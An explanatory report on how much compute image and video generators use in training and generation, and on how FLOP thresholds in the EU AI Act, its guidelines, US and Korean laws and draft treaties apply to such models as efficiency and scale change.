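# The compute used by image and video generators, and how long a FLOP-based regulatory threshold can last

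## How image and video generators use compute

Text-to-image and text-to-video models produce a picture or a video clip from a written description. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over several steps. Building such a model takes a very large amount of arithmetic, known as "compute", and so does running it for millions of users. Some governments now use the amount of compute used in training to decide which AI models a law covers, and the European Union's two thresholds are 10^23 and 10^25 operations. How well a fixed threshold works over time depends on how much compute these models take and whether that amount is rising or falling.

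### Compute as a count

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures a total, while chip makers quote a speed in FLOP per second, which looks almost the same in writing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, an AI processor with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (about 605,000 seconds).

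Totals this large are easiest to compare by their exponents. Each increase of one in the exponent is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude, so 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23.

The operations come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large image model has billions of them. Running the model means multiplying the input by the parameters and adding up the results, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each piece of input. In training, the computer also measures the error in the output and works out how to change each parameter to reduce it. These extra steps take about twice as much arithmetic as running the model, so one training pass takes about three times as much in total.

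Training compute is the sum of all these passes. Most of it usually goes into one long run, called pre-training, and developers then adjust the model in a stage called fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures date from 2024, before developers of language models began to use a lot of compute in the later stages. There was also no standard way to measure the total at the time. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method mattered little while the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is fair for the overall trend, but the method can matter to a developer whose model is just under a legal limit.

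Training compute is used once, before the model is released. Compute per output is the amount the finished model uses to generate one image or clip, and multiplying it by the number of outputs gives the total compute used to generate them. As an illustrative example, if a model took 10^23 FLOP to train and uses 10^15 FLOP per image, generating 100 million images takes as much compute as training did. A popular service can pass that point quickly.

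The three quantities can also move in different directions. Suppose the developer uses another 10^21 FLOP for distillation, which here means training a second version of the model to reach the same result in fewer steps. This adds 1% to training compute. If it cuts compute per image by 90% and the lower price brings in twenty times as many requests, the service as a whole uses twice as much compute as before. Image generation may therefore get cheaper and still need more data centres.

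### Making one image

When a user requests an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a text encoder, usually a language model or part of one, first converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The encoder runs once and uses a small share of the compute.

Most image generators start with random noise in a compressed form of the picture, called a latent, because a 1,024-by-1,024 picture has about 3.1 million colour values, three for each pixel. A separate network, the autoencoder, does the compressing. A common design shrinks each side eightfold and keeps 16 numbers at each point of the resulting 128-by-128 grid, or about 262,000 numbers, a twelfth of the original. The generator then cuts the grid into patches of two by two points and treats each patch as one token, so this picture has 4,096 tokens.

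A diffusion transformer, which uses the same type of network as modern language models, processes all 4,096 tokens together. Each layer compares every token with every other, which is how the two halves of a face come to match.

What the network does with the tokens follows from how developers train it. They take a real image in latent form, x₀, and mix it with random noise, ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

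x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

At t = 0 the image is clean and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a caption, and training adjusts the parameters until its output comes as close as possible to v = ε − x₀, the direction that leads from the clean image to the noise. (This version is called flow matching. Older diffusion models mix in the noise by a different formula, but the procedure is much the same.)

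Generation runs the process backwards. It starts at t = 1 with noise alone. The network estimates v, and the program moves the latent a short way in the opposite direction:

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · v

With 50 denoising steps, the step size Δ is 0.02. A single large step would need far less compute but would produce a blurry image, because the best single estimate from pure noise is something like an average of every image that could fit the prompt. A small first step settles only the rough layout, and the next estimate starts from a latent in which that layout is already fixed.

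Many generators run the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it. The program takes the difference between the two estimates and exaggerates it:

v = v_without + w · (v_with − v_without)

Here w is a number above 1, often around 3 to 8. This technique, called guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. It also doubles the compute, so 50 steps take 100 passes through the network. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder runs once to turn the finished latent into pixels.

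Each time a training image comes up, the network processes it at a single noise level, which takes about as much compute as three forward passes. Generating an image of the same size with guidance and 50 steps takes 100 forward passes, or about 33 times as much compute. The operator can change the number of steps after training, so the same model, with the same recorded training compute, can use five times as much compute on one image as on another.

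### Video, and generators that work in sequence

A video model uses the same procedure on a larger block of data. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames. Because neighbouring frames are similar, video autoencoders compress in time as well as space. The compression in time is often about fourfold, which leaves around 30 latent frames. At 1,280 by 720 pixels and with the same patches as before, each latent frame holds 3,600 tokens and the clip about 108,000, roughly 26 times as many as the single image. Compute grows by more than that because the transformer compares every token with every other. The number of comparisons rises with the square of the token count, here by a factor of almost 700. The model has to process the whole clip, or at least long stretches of it, together at each step to keep details consistent, such as the coat on a person who walks behind a tree and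 reappears.

Autoregressive generators produce an image the way a language model produces text, one token at a time, with each token depending on all the earlier ones. The tokens usually come from a fixed vocabulary of a few thousand or more visual building blocks, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. If the program keeps its intermediate results in memory, it only has to process the new token at each step. Generating 4,096 tokens then takes about as many operations as one full pass over the image, whereas the guided diffusion model above needs 100 passes. If the two networks are the same size, the autoregressive model uses about a hundredth of the FLOP, or a fiftieth if it also uses guidance.

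The gap in time and money is much narrower. The model generates tokens one at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again, so it spends much of its time moving data and relatively little calculating. Operators can offset part of this by serving many requests at once.

Some systems combine the two methods, with an autoregressive model laying out the image and a diffusion model filling in the detail. Others are native multimodal models, in which one network handles language and generates images or video. It is hard to say how much of these models' training compute goes toward image or video generation.

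### From FLOP to chip-hours and dollars

To turn a FLOP total into machine time, divide it by the speed that the chips really achieve:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the average share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and large runs stop for faults. Large training runs have commonly achieved between 30% and 50%. For simplicity, Heim and Koessler assume that an A100 runs at its full peak speed for a week. At 40% utilisation, the same week yields about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

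Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, 10^23 FLOP takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or just under three days on a cluster of 1,000 H100s. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $140,000, which a small company or a well-funded university group could afford. 10^25 FLOP would take a hundred times as many chip-hours, about 6.9 million, or about a month on 10,000 chips, and would cost about $14 million.

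A model with 10 billion parameters uses around 6 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it trains on, so 10^23 FLOP is enough to train it on about 1.7 trillion tokens. That is roughly 400 million training passes over pictures of 4,096 tokens each, leaving aside the extra compute needed to compare tokens with each other. In practice, developers do much of the training on smaller pictures, which have fewer tokens, so they train on far more pictures.

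A developer can increase the total by using faster chips or more of them, running them for longer, or raising utilisation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, separated these factors for leading AI models in general, not image or video models specifically. Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. Each year, the number of chips rose by a factor of 1.7, the length of training runs by 1.5, the speed of the chips by 1.4 and utilisation by only about 1.1, an estimate based on just 22 models. These factors multiply to slightly less than 4.2 because hardware details are missing for some models. Most of the growth therefore came from developers using more chips for longer.

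The price is the least certain number in the conversion, and $2 is low for late 2026. An index of H100 rental prices on SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Customers who commit for a year pay less, but their price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By 7 September 2026 the H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The cloud company Nebius then raised its on-demand rate from $3.85 to $4.50 from 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The rise may not last, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in late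 November.

| Training compute | H100 hours at 40% utilisation | At $2.00 an hour | At $3.28 an hour | At $4.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $139,000 | $228,000 | $313,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 694,000 | $1.4 million | $2.3 million | $3.1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $13.9 million | $22.8 million | $31.3 million |

Moving to a newer chip lowers the cost of a training run only slightly. Nvidia's B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September, according to 정, which is about twice the price of the H100 for a little more than twice the speed. Lower precision makes more difference. Recent chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a run that can use it needs fewer chip-hours for the same number of operations. These figures cover only a single successful training run. Trial runs, failed runs, data and salaries are extra, and for a new model they can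 cost more than the run itself.

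## What the compute thresholds say about image and video models

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower one of 10^23 FLOP and also name text-to-image and text-to-video models. Developers mostly face paperwork at the lower threshold and take on safety duties as well at the higher one. California, New York and South Korea start at 10^26 FLOP and have no separate compute threshold for image or video models.

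### How the Commission arrived at 10^23

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(63) defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It is hard for a developer to check a model against this definition, but the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, give some guidance. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. Under recital 98, a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on "a large amount of data", but neither recital specifies how much.

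Under the Commission's test, a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The Commission used training compute because it thought it unworkable to list every capability that such a model must have. Compute is a single figure that reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and a developer can estimate it without testing what the model can do. The Commission conceded that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

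The Commission acknowledged that the case for including image and video models is weaker than the case for language models. Models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video models typically have a "narrower range" of capabilities and uses. The Commission included them anyway because they can generate many different visual outputs, and it reasoned that this flexibility serves many distinct tasks. This reasoning is open to dispute, since drawing a bicycle and drawing a cathedral are arguably the same task with different subjects. But a customer who uses a model for both packaging and storyboards would probably call those different jobs, and the Commission's position has some support in recital 99, which mentions images and video.

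The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, proposed a figure ten times lower in its draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). Under that proposal, a model would be presumed general-purpose if it could generate text or images and took more than 10^22 FLOP to train. The draft did not include video, so a model that made only video would have counted only if its generality and capabilities were comparable to those of the models the presumption covered.

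In the final version, the European Commission added text-to-video and raised the figure to 10^23 FLOP. According to a footnote, it raised the figure because it had dropped several models from the draft's sample. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained these models purely for research, using less than 10^23 FLOP each, and the Commission decided they did not represent what the Act should cover. The change also spares many small developers, since a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 to $31,000 at $2 to $4.50 per H100 hour.

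Eight reference models remain, seven of them language models, with training compute between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The only image generator is a diffusion model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips. The Commission assumed a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation:

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, the estimate would be about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the threshold. Developers may choose how to estimate compute as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30%, so either figure could pass as an honest estimate of the same run. A billion parameters does not reliably correspond to 10^23 FLOP for language models either. The largest one in the sample has 3.8 billion parameters but used less than 10^23 FLOP.

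Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not lower the total for regulatory purposes.

### Exceptions in both directions

In exceptional cases, a model above 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose because it lacks generality or can do only a narrow set of tasks well. The guidelines illustrate this with several hypothetical models, most of them well above the threshold.

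| Example in the guidelines | Training compute | Meets the 10^23 criterion? | General-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Likely |
| Text model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No | No |
| Model that increases the resolution of images (upscaling) | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Model that fills in damaged or missing parts of images (inpainting) | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
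| Model that turns text into speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Model that makes music from prompts with lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Model of weather patterns | 10^24 FLOP | No | No, if it does only this well |

None of the examples is a text-to-image or text-to-video model. A company whose model makes only logos, or only product photographs, has to argue that its model is like the upscaler. That argument might succeed, but it almost certainly would not for a general image generator. The exception is also easy to lose, because many current image models can create a picture from a prompt, repair part of it and enlarge it, which is more than a single narrow task.

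The upscaler starts from a picture and needs no text, so it is not really a text-to-image model. The Commission still treated it as meeting the criterion because it "can generate images". On that reading, a model that animates a photograph without a text prompt would probably meet the criterion too, although a developer who takes "text-to-video" literally would conclude that it doesn't.

Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, though the guidelines contain no example of such a model. A low FLOP count is therefore good evidence, but no guarantee, that the developer of a small, efficient image generator is outside the rules.

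### Duties above 10^23

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or person that places a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere, and offering the model as a free download can be enough. A European Commission question-and-answer page on the guidelines lists what the provider must do:

- keep technical documentation of the model's architecture, training process, data, compute and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request;
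- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if the provider is based elsewhere.

None of these duties requires the provider to test whether the model is dangerous. For image and video generators, copyright is likely to be the most contentious part, because developers train them on very large collections of pictures and clips, many from the web. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that a separate duty to mark AI-generated images and video applies regardless of training compute.

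Providers of open-source models do not need to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the data summary. In the European Commission's view, releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal its training data.

The Commission defines open source strictly. The developer has to publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and anyone must be able to use, modify and redistribute it without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it charges users above a certain size. These conditions exclude some well-known image models that anyone can freely download. Stability AI, for example, released Stable Diffusion 3.5 under a licence that is free only for organisations with less than $1 million in annual revenue.

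Some developers keep their models out of the EU. Tencent's licence for its video generator HunyuanVideo does not cover the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Under the guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU market is not the provider there. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

### The 10^25 presumption

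The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with these capabilities counts as having systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack. The open-source exemptions no longer apply.

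The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve chips long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, so a notification can be due before the model has been trained. The total also covers more than it does for the 10^23 criterion, such as the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible.

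The presumption covers only general-purpose models, so an upscaler trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would fall outside the rules at both levels if upscaling were all it could do well.

A text-to-video model of that size would be a harder case. Its provider could use evidence such as benchmark results to argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards such as content filters do not help this argument, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a risk that still exists.

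The outcome would depend on which models the Commission compares the video generator with. If it uses the best language models, the provider of a video generator that cannot write code or plan an attack has a good argument that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission's remark about the narrower range of visual models supports this. But a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may well be among the most advanced video generators. The guidelines do not settle which comparison applies, although they include input and output modalities in the information that a provider should submit.

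The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the number of users and the type of input and output. It names text-to-image as one type and refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", which suggests that the Commission could judge an image model against other image models. That would let it designate a popular generator trained with modest compute.

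### Legal force and enforcement

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so ignoring them is risky.

Suppose a company trains an image model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and prepares no documentation because it considers the model too narrow to be general-purpose. The Commission would probably start from the view that the model is general-purpose, and could fine the company. If the company challenged the fine in court, the judges would decide whether the model fits the definition in Article 3(63) and could disregard the 10^23 figure, which comes from the Commission's guidelines. They would have less freedom with the 10^25 figure, which the EU's legislators wrote into Article 51. The Commission can also revise or withdraw its guidelines by itself, while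 changing the 10^25 figure takes a formal legal act.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Fines go up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small image or video company could be fined well over 3% of its turnover. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

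The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties, so the 10^25 FLOP threshold already affects what the Office asks. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), so it is unclear whether any of them specialise in images or video.

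The Commission's public statements have mostly concerned other kinds of AI. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict or even recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

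Both thresholds depend largely on developers' own figures. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that whether the most demanding duties apply depends on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including the amount of compute used. Verification matters more for closed image and video models, whose developers often publish neither parameter counts nor chip-hours.

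### Thresholds outside the EU

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is a thousand times the EU's lower figure, and training a model at that scale would cost about $139 million in chip time at $2 per H100 hour. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, but doesn't name any type of output. An image or video model could fit that description, though, as in the EU, it is unclear whether one would count as general enough.

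New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included a second condition, a compute cost of more than $100 million, but at recent prices a run of 10^26 FLOP generally costs more than that anyway. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments modelled on the Californian law. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and a decree under it sets 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for the act's risk-management duties. The threshold is the same whether a system produces text or pictures.

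A government can set different compute thresholds for different types of model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It set no separate threshold for image and video models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has proposed much lower limits in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring of every training run above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24. Further training of models that predate the treaty could use at most 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues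 chose 10^24 because they expect models below that level to be safe with current algorithms and wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

The draft treaty is aimed at superintelligence, but its limits would apply to image and video models by default. It allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the treaty's technical body considers safe, but it doesn't name image generation. The one-billion-parameter image model in the Commission's sample would fall in the monitored range. Its developer would have to submit all of the code and data before training and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from both the United States and China would also have to give written approval on site. In the EU, the same model might barely reach the level at which its developer has to write documentation.

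Other treaty proposals are less strict. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found four with specific thresholds: the one by Scher and colleagues, and those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. Three of the four also limit processing speed, in FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Training compute: licence or monitoring above | Training compute: ban above | Speed: licence or monitoring above | Speed: ban above |
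|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100 chips (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second) | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |

A speed limit restricts how many chips can work together. A limit of 10^19 FLOP per second corresponds to around 10,000 H100s at peak speed, and 10^20 to around 100,000. Scher and colleagues use their much lower limit to stop developers from doing large training runs in secret. They calculate that 16 H100s running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 18 days. Biden's order also required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations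 per second.

None of these laws or proposals limits the compute that a finished model uses to make one image or clip. A limit on a cluster's speed affects that compute only indirectly. If an image takes 10^15 FLOP, a cluster running at 10^19 FLOP per second can make 10,000 images a second. If a new model needs ten times as much compute per image, the same cluster makes 1,000 images a second and stays within the limit.

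## Four views of the trend and what it does to a threshold

The EU's thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP stay fixed until the EU changes them, while developers keep changing how they build models. Some people expect the thresholds to cover too many models, and others expect them to cover too few. Image and video generators may also become part of larger language models, in which case their own compute would no longer matter. Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to measure. Nearly all of these arguments are about AI in general and were made mostly with language models in mind, so they may not hold for image and video models.

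### Rising compute and too many models

One view is that the EU should raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which is meant to pick out the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above it and a few more that outsiders estimated were above it. If developers use more compute every year, models well behind the leaders will pass it too. Their developers will then take on the safety duties, and the AI Office will have to spread its staff over all of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

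In January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties took effect that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut it. In October, the German government asked for criteria that go beyond computing power (heise online, *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*). A higher threshold would only exempt models, while extra criteria could also bring small ones under the rules.

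The Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The discussion so far concerns the 10^25 figure and general-purpose models as a whole. For image and video models, the same argument applies sooner, at the much lower level of 10^23 FLOP. If their training compute is rising, almost every serious image generator will eventually exceed that level. But the duties there are mostly paperwork, so covering too many models does less harm than it would at 10^25.

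### Falling compute and too few models

A FLOP threshold works best if a given amount of compute always produces about the same capability. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that it doesn't, because developers can improve a model in many ways that add little to its training compute. They can remove duplicates and poor examples from the data, so the model learns as much from less. They can also fine-tune it to follow instructions, train it on the outputs of a stronger model, or let it look things up. Occasionally a new type of network changes the relationship between compute and capability, as convolutional networks did for image recognition and transformers did for language. Hooker expects another such change, since current networks need enormous scale to learn things that are rare in their data. Any fixed threshold is therefore likely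 to fail, because capable models will keep appearing below it.

Much of the evidence comes from language models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also points out that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon, with 180 billion. But a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon therefore took about five times as much compute as the small Llama, though it has more than twenty times as many parameters.

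Hooker gives the example of a network that Google trained in 2012 to recognise cats in pictures, using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. The second team needed far less hardware but not necessarily fewer FLOP, because graphics chips mainly do the same arithmetic faster.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) also takes an example from image recognition. In less than a year, researchers raised accuracy on a standard test from 81.8% to 84.4% and cut the compute for one pass over one image from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion FLOP. Training compute would fall by the same share only if the newer model trained on no more images than the old one.

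Hooker briefly notes that, among notable AI systems released since 2010, image generators tended to need far less training compute than language models. One of the best image generators could therefore be trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, even without any gain in efficiency. Governments could set a separate threshold for each type of model, but they would have to find the right number for each, and developers could exploit the categories. Under President Biden's order, for example, a developer could avoid the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data to just under half of its training data. Hooker prefers a threshold that changes with the models released each year and includes other measures besides compute.

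Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond FLOPs*, published in the online Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. They accept that companies need a clear rule, because a test with many qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether they were covered, but they object to basing the rule on FLOP. They describe several newer designs that need less arithmetic, such as "mixture of experts" models, which run only part of the network for each input. Another is Griffin, a Google DeepMind language model that performed about as well as standard transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They expect such models to compete with today's leading models and make the current thresholds obsolete. None of their examples is an image or video generator.

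Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that a threshold could push developers towards designs that use little compute, whether or not those designs are safer. Or developers might stop training just below the threshold and release a model that makes more mistakes than it would have with more training. For example, an image developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP could get below the EU's lower threshold by training about a tenth less, and the pictures would probably be only slightly worse.

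Supporters of regulation share the concern about efficiency. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for regulating through compute but acknowledges that better hardware and software will gradually weaken many of the methods it discusses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls efficiency gains the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. It proposes lowering the threshold, the opposite of what France and Germany want. Even with a lower threshold, regulating by compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

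### How both trends can hold at once

The largest training runs can grow while the compute needed for a given quality falls. Hooker calls this combination a "bifurcation". The Commission also sees both trends. According to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in 2025 that many models were probably above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached leading capabilities with less compute.

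Suppose the largest video model takes 10^24 FLOP to train. Each year, the largest run grows fourfold and the compute needed to match the original model falls by two-thirds.

| Years later | Largest training run | Compute needed to match the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |

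After two years, the leading developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP. After three years, a small company can match the original model with less than 10^23 FLOP and about $50,000 of chip time, at $2 per H100 hour.

The two camps can agree on every number in this table and still want to move the threshold in opposite directions, because they have different aims. A regulator that wants to supervise only the leaders has to raise the threshold as the leaders grow. One that wants to supervise every model that can do what the original model did has to lower it each year to a third of its previous value. The Act's wording about the "most advanced" models favours the first aim. But if people can misuse a video model to impersonate someone, they can still do so after a better model comes out. A single fixed number cannot serve both aims for long, and Regnier said that the Commission should add benchmarks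 as well as adjust the threshold.

### Image generation inside language models

Some developers, including OpenAI with GPT-4o in 2025, have moved image generation into their main language models. If most of the market follows, the language model's compute will largely determine which rules apply, and the trend for separate image and video generators will matter much less.

This view has no well-known advocate in the debate about thresholds and is mostly an inference from how companies build their products. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn come close to it when they say that training on text, images and audio together can take more compute than training on text alone, but they draw no conclusion about image generators.

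Suppose a native multimodal model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and 2% of that, or 10^24 FLOP, goes towards images. A separate image generator trained with 10^24 FLOP would be well below the 10^25 presumption, but the same ability in the larger model is subject to the full set of safety duties. Halving or doubling the compute spent on images would not change the larger model's legal status. A fixed threshold would then last about as long for image generation as it does for language models, where there is the same disagreement over whether compute is rising or falling.

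The view holds only if separate generators disappear. A company that sells only video has little reason to train a leading language model, and a small image model can be much cheaper to run than a large multimodal one. Some chatbots also pass requests for pictures to a separate image model, so a single product can contain two models. Hooker complained in 2024 that regulators had not said whether to add up the compute of all the models in such a chain.

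### Harm that needs little compute

Some critics, including van der Geest (2025), think it matters little whether compute is rising or falling. *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, van der Geest's article in Tech Policy Press, uses as its main example a simple risk-profiling algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm considered people's income and whether they had dual nationality, and it wrongly flagged many low-income and minority families. The consequences included unjust debt collection, family separations and suicides. No plausible compute threshold would have covered that system. Van der Geest wants regulators to ask who uses a system, for what decisions and with what effect on people, and to treat FLOP as one input among several.

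The Dutch case shows that a small system can do great harm, but not whether larger models carry additional risks, which are the risks the thresholds are meant to address.

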